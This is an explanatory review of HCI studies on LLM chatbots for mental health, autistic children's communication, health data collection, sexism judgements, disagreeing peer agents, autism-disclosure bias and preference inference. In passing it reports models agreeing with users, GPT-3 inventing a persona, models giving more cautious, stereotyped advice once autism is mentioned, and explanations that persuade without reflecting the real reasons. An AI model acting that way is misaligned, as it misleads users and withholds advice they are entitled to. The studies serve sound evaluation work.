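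The children's experience is harder to interpret. They chose 2,244 cards, and some of their choices surprised their parents. One boy who had flown a drone on a school trip pressed "scared". His mother hadn't known that he understood the word, but it made sense to her because he is afraid of heights. Ten of the 11 children used the card that asks the parent a question, which every parent had thought unlikely. But five parents sometimes doubted that their child meant to communicate, because the child seemed to treat the cards as a game and pressed them to hear the sounds. The researchers also tried to survey the children but left out the results because not all of them gave valid answers. The evidence about the children's experience therefore comes from their behaviour and their parents' interpretations.

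Parents rated the suitability of the words on the cards 4.7 out of 7 and the pictures 4.3, lower than their ratings of the app as a whole. They blamed speech recognition errors and suggestions that did not suit Korean culture. The system generated English text with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then translated it into Korean with other software, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the translation service DeepL. A developer today could have a newer model write in Korean from the start. Better models are less likely to resolve the researchers' other concern, that an LLM trained mainly on non-autistic people's writing may push autistic children towards non-autistic ways of talking, just as advice to autistic users may rest on stereotypes.

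Autiverse, which the group presented at CHI 2026, is a journaling app for autistic adolescents, for whom a page of text can be a barrier. An AI character asks about the day step by step, and the app turns the answers into a four-panel comic strip that the adolescent can edit. In a two-week trial with ten adolescents and their parents, the parents learned new details of their children's days. Teenagers might not always want to share these details, so such an app needs a way to keep some entries private.

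### Control, privacy and supervision

| | MindfulDiary | ChaCha | AACessTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers the conversation | GPT-4, within set stages | GPT-4, within set stages | Parent and child, with suggestions from GPT-4 |
| Who could see it in the trial | Psychiatrists and researchers | Researchers | The parent and researchers |
| Who could step in | Psychiatrists, after an alert or on review | An adult at the session | The parent, at any time |
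| Main model | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4, June 2023 version |

AACessTalk has the most immediate supervision. A parent sitting next to the child can ignore a silly hint or explain an odd card, so a mistake by the model causes a few seconds of confusion. CareCall's teleoperators hear a problem only after the call. In MindfulDiary, the patient reads GPT-4's replies alone, and a psychiatrist may miss an alert.

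Parents can also interfere with a trial. Although the researchers had told families not to do this, one mother at first guided her son's hand to the cards in the order she thought was correct, until he refused to go on. An app cannot easily detect such guidance, and its log would record only a sensible sequence of words, as if the child had chosen them himself. Psychiatrists have similar power over patients, who may write what they think will get them a change of medication or keep them out of hospital.

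### Evidence of benefit and harm

Kim and colleagues surveyed the MindfulDiary patients three times about depression, anxiety and coping, but left the results out of the paper as beyond its scope. An average improvement would have been weak evidence that MindfulDiary helped, since all the patients were receiving treatment and there was no comparison group. The scores would still have shown whether anyone got much worse. A table in the review *Applying and Evaluating Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024) lists the depression and anxiety scales among MindfulDiary's measures of "beneficence". A reader who sees only the table could easily think that the trial had reported an effect on symptoms.

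In Choi and colleagues' survey, parents' frustration when their child did not follow their guidance fell from 4.3 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in supporting the child's development rose from 3.1 to 4.0. These were the only statistically significant changes among seven questions. With seven independent questions and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A common correction divides the 5% by seven, and only the fall in frustration passes that stricter test.

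Even that change may not have come from the app. Every evening after a conversation, the researchers sent parents a transcript and asked them to reflect on it. Many parents realized from these transcripts that they had been speaking to their autistic child in short commands, or differently than to the child's siblings. They might have learned the same thing by recording dinner once a week and answering a few good questions about it. Choi and colleagues say it is difficult to attribute the changes directly to two weeks with the system.

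Like OmniTrack's trial, these trials were too small to show that the tools are safe. Even if no incidents occurred, the true rate of harm could still be about one in ten for MindfulDiary patients and nearly one in four for AACessTalk families. Both trials also screened out people who seemed likely to have trouble with the tool, so harm could be more common in ordinary use than among the participants.

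Reviews can label such trials as more clinical than they were. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) classifies what appears to be AACessTalk as "mediating clinical communication", although the conversations took place at home and the researchers told parents that the app was not a teaching aid. The trials also rely on closed models, a pattern Pang and colleagues found across the field. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that later versions of GPT might behave differently in their system and recommend comparing several models.

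Larger trials with a comparison group would settle more than further trials of this kind. For MindfulDiary, researchers could randomly assign outpatients to the chatbot or a plain diary app, have psychiatrists read both, and compare symptoms, missed appointments and emergencies over several months. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from having a doctor read the diary, and a hospital could provide that benefit without the risks of an LLM. For AACessTalk, half the families could use a version with the button, the fixed cards and the evening transcripts but no LLM suggestions. The researchers could record conversations before and during the trial, and have raters who do not know which version each family used judge how much the child was communicating.

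## Experiments on prompts, explanations and AI advice

Jo and colleagues could not be sure how much of the extra disclosure came from CareCall's memory, since other things had changed too. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only one sentence of a prompt or one fact about the user. Such experiments are usually less realistic, though, because participants often have a single session and much of what they discuss is made up, sometimes by an LLM.

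Young-Ho Kim is last author of only one of the seven papers below, the one about prompts for health chatbots, and is one of several collaborators on the other six.

### Getting a chatbot to ask every question

Wei and colleagues compared four prompt designs to see which would collect the most health information. Two described the wanted items in ordinary sentences, and two listed them like a form with blanks. One of each kind also told the chatbot to show empathy. The 48 participants had up to eight conversations each, one about a good day and one about a bad day for each of sleep, food, work and exercise. The instructions gave them a scenario, such as having slept badly, and they could invent the details instead of reporting on their own lives.

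The "sleep expert" chatbot is scored on how many of five items it collects. In an invented conversation, it asks about last night and the person replies, "I went to bed at midnight, but the baby woke me twice and I feel awful." This reply fills two items, the bedtime and the waking, for a score of 40%. It leaves out how long the person took to fall asleep and when they got up. "Awful" doesn't count as a rating of sleep quality, because Wei and colleagues required a number from 1 to 10. Asking next when the person got up could raise the score to 60%, but asking how old the baby is would leave it at 40%, even though that question may make the chatbot seem more attentive.

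Across 374 conversations, the chatbots collected 79% of the items. They got the first item on the list about 90% of the time, but in conversations about sleep and work they missed the last one (for sleep, the rating) about 40% of the time. CareCall's developers had refused to offer a dementia questionnaire because the chatbot might skip questions, and these figures suggest their concern was justified. A chatbot with an independent 79% chance of covering each of ten questions would cover all ten about 9% of the time (0.79¹⁰).

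When the prompt used the form-like list, chatbots collected 83% of the items with the empathy line and 77% without it, a difference that could be chance. When the prompt used ordinary sentences, they collected 72% with the line and 83% without it, a statistically significant difference. Chatbots given ordinary sentences and the empathy line spent more of their messages responding to what people had said, which left fewer for the required questions. The line produced more expressions of sympathy, but participants' ratings of the chatbots' empathy did not differ significantly between prompts, perhaps because the groups were small.

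The chatbots also collected less information about bad days (75%) than about good ones (82%). This would be a problem in a health service, where a nurse most needs to hear about sleepless nights and skipped meals. Participants always described the good day first, so boredom may explain some of the gap.

About 7% of the chatbots' messages were faulty, and more than half of those were repetitions. GPT-3 tends to continue patterns in its prompt, so each repetition made another more likely. Some messages discussed the participant in the third person. One participant said they planned to gain 50 kg of fat and asked how many Snickers bars this would take. The chatbot suggested three a day, based on an incorrect figure of about 1,000 calories per bar.

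Current models make far fewer such errors than GPT-3 did in 2022. The conflict between responding to people and finishing the list will probably last longer, because people lose patience when asked too many questions.

### Arguments without a right answer

*The Explanation That Hits Home*, a CSCW 2024 paper listed by NAVER AI Lab and written by Sharon Ferguson and colleagues, is about the characteristics of verbal explanations that affect people's perception in subjective decisions. Whether a remark was sexist is one such decision. It has no simple check, so someone who asks an AI about it has to judge the argument.

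Four of its five authors also worked on a study comparing people's arguments with those of language models. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, collected 101 descriptions of possible sexism from online forums and social media, such as a man offering to do things for women out of chivalry. (NAVER still lists the paper under an earlier title, "They Didn't Mean To".) The researchers asked 104 people in the United States about five or six cases each, and gave every case to each of four models three times. They then coded each answer for its verdict and whose point of view it considered.

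| Share of answers | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| It depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| No verdict | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Considers harm to the victim | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Considers the accused person's side | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |

People and the newer models called a similar share of cases sexist, but in the remaining cases people mostly answered no, while the models often answered that it depended. The models also mentioned harm to the victim far more often. Aoyagui and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct. They argue that an AI adviser is useful if it raises points the person had not considered, and by this standard the newer models can be useful.

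Part of the difference between the human and model answers may come from length, since a longer answer has room for more points of view. Someone filling in an online survey has little reason to write more than "not sexist, people are just rude sometimes", whereas the GPT models could write up to about 240 words and Llama more. The researchers also discarded 209 of the 516 human answers as nonsensical or incomplete, but none from the three newer models. People discussing a real incident with a friend would probably consider more points of view than the survey respondents did.

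The models were also not very consistent. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all three times in only 58% of the cases. Someone who asks once sees a confident answer and can't tell that a second try might give a different verdict. GPT-3's answers also tended to include made-up personal details, which could mislead people. One answer said it was a mother of three daughters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead tended to state that an AI has no personal opinions.

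### An AI partner that disagrees

LLMs tend to agree with people, which makes them poor partners for a student who needs to hear objections. Tanprasert and colleagues tried to correct this in *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*. They drew on a teaching method called constructive controversy, in which learners with a shared goal argue different positions rationally and try to combine the best of both.

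Each of the 144 students prepared arguments for a debate with two AI partners. One had only general instructions, with a common goal and a built-in disagreement. Continuous moderation held the other to detailed rules for skilled disagreement. The researchers told only some of the students about the design of the partners.

Students who wanted control liked the loosely instructed partner because it stopped arguing when they asked it to. Students who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the strict one and said it stimulated their creativity. This pattern is plausible, but the researchers identified the two types of student from what participants wrote and did during the same study, so a student's experience with a partner may have influenced the label.

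The result about disclosure is stronger, because the researchers controlled who received the information. Students who knew about the design thought less of the partner's abilities. Perhaps an objection seems less clever to someone who knows that the AI has instructions to object. This gives companies an incentive not to explain how a chatbot works, since doing so could make it look worse even if it behaves the same. The study covered only one session, so it is unclear whether the effect would fade as students got used to their partner, or whether students would learn more over a term.

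### What changes when a user mentions autism

Some autistic people tell a chatbot about their autism in the hope of getting more suitable advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how this disclosure changes the advice. They started with 12 documented stereotypes, such as autistic people being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. Six LLMs then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 1,440.

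Before testing the effect of mentioning autism, the researchers checked that the dilemmas measured what they were supposed to by adding a sentence in which the user claimed either the stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as poor or good social skills. This changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared prompts that did and did not mention autism. The six models gave about 345,000 answers, with ten runs in each of the four conditions.

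The main measure is the difference between two rates, divided by the larger one:

gap = |*P*(autism mentioned) − *P*(not mentioned)| / max(*P*(autism mentioned), *P*(not mentioned))

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, recommended declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% when the user did not. The gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. This measure is relative, so a change from 5% to 10% gives the same gap as one from 40% to 80%.

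Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, far more than chance would produce. On average, it made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. Their advice changed little in the dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

It is less clear that stereotypes cause all of this. If a model treated "I am autistic" as meaning "I am introverted", the two statements should change its advice most in the same dilemmas. Wohn and colleagues found moderate correlations of this kind for some stereotypes, but each model's average across the 12 stereotypes was low, between 0.01 and 0.33. The models may have learned to give more cautious advice to anyone who mentions a disability. Advice not to confront a rude stranger, which the researchers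 link to the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, could just as well be a precaution for the user's safety.

Wohn, who is autistic, also interviewed 11 autistic adults about examples of the advice. One woman was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking a person out. Another appreciated the caution because she did not want an AI to push her into burnout. A third said of the caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Most said they would still tell a chatbot about their autism, and only one said he would not. Some suggested describing particular traits or needs instead of giving the diagnosis alone, or asking the same question with and without mentioning the diagnosis.

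These suggestions help only people who write their own prompts. In apps made for autistic users, such as AACessTalk and Autiverse, the developers decide whether the prompt mentions autism. They could run a comparison like Wohn and colleagues' on their own prompts before anyone uses the app.

The study's percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers forced the models to choose one of two options, which participants found unrealistic, whereas a normal reply could recommend a compromise, such as going for one drink and leaving early. All six models are also at least one generation behind current models.

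### Explanations that persuade

The interviews also produced some uncomfortable evidence that a model's explanations can make people trust it more. Participants first saw bar charts of how often a model recommended each option with and without a mention of autism, and many assumed that the reasoning behind the difference was biased or condescending. After reading the model's explanation for one of its choices, they judged the reasoning less harshly. One woman had expected condescension and was surprised that the explanation mentioned the autistic person's comfort.

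The explanation had not changed the pattern in the chart. An LLM can write a considerate reason for almost any choice, and the reason need not reflect what led to that choice. In everyday use, people see the persuasive reason but never the chart, which might make them doubt it. The evidence that explanations sway people this way comes from 11 interviews using examples the researchers picked, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. An experiment could give people the same advice, randomly with or without the model's explanation, and compare how many follow it.

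A study from outside NAVER found a similar mismatch with visual explanations. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that when researchers added noise to a system's estimates of whether words were positive or negative, people became worse at predicting its output but found it just as predictable. Heat maps also made the system seem more predictable than bar charts with the same information did. Users' own ratings may therefore be a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

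### Letting users set the criteria

The disagreement among Wohn and colleagues' participants makes advice hard to score, because a cautious answer can be right for one person and wrong for another. One solution is to let people write the scoring criteria themselves, as in EvalLM, a CHI 2024 system by Tae Soo Kim of KAIST and colleagues, including Young-Ho Kim. A developer describes in ordinary language what a good output looks like, and an LLM evaluates a prompt's outputs against that description. For example, the developer of a sleep chatbot might write the criteria "gets a number for sleep quality" and "does not repeat itself", find that the outputs fail the first, and rewrite the prompt.

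People do not always know their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of a similar tool from another team, nine expert users kept refining their standards as they graded more outputs. This is a good reason to let users revise criteria while they look at examples, but scores from before and after a revision may not be comparable. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a later tool in which users refine their criteria on a few test cases before applying the finished version to a large set of outputs.

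### Inferring what a user wants

Most chatbot users will complain about a reply and hope the next one is better, but never write criteria. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLMs can learn from such complaints when a person wants different things in different situations. In its example, a researcher writes papers with two colleagues, one who has objected to computational methods and one who champions them, so the researcher wants the AI to emphasize different methods depending on the co-author.

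The LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the test. It created 252 fictional people and gave each a set of contexts, such as a colleague, a place or a tool, with a preference for each context. Two separate LLMs then played the person and the assistant in a series of conversations. The LLM playing the person never stated the preference outright, but kept criticizing the replies until one matched the preference. The researchers made three test cases from each fictional person, 756 in total, each with eight past conversations and a new request. In one kind of case, the preference is stable; in another, the person has an opposite preference in a different context; and in the third, the person has changed their mind. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers edited about 9% of the cases.

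The model under test has to state the preference that applies to the new request. Another LLM, GPT-4o, splits the true and the inferred preference into separate points and matches them, giving half credit for partial matches. Precision is the share of the model's points that are right, and recall is the share of the true points that it found. If the true preference has three points and a model lists four, two of which match, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 57%.

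| Model (all from early 2025 or before) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with only the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40% | 64% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 43% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 29% | 53% |

Much of the failure came from the models' trouble working out which past conversations mattered. Scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when the researchers removed the irrelevant conversations (last column), and in a sample of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% applied a preference from the wrong context. Writing a suitable reply was much easier. When the researchers told the models the preference, nine of the ten produced replies that GPT-4o scored above 8.6 out of 10.

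CareCall, a chatbot with long-term memory, stored facts about a person's health without recording when the person wanted to talk about them, and some users found its questions unwelcome. Summaries of past conversations, a common form of memory, helped the weaker models in CUPID a lot, did little for the strong ones, and slightly lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length. A summary can drop the detail that links a preference to its context.

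Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and would probably score much better. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can infer real users' preferences, because the fictional people are unusually cooperative. They name the relevant context in every request, hold a preference that fits in a sentence and keep giving feedback until they are satisfied. Real users forget to mention the context, contradict themselves or settle for a mediocre reply. Kim and colleagues chose artificial conversations because they needed to know the right answer, which a chat log rarely contains. They could get both realistic conversations and known answers by asking volunteers to write down what they want before each request, then testing whether a model can infer it from the volunteers' past chats.
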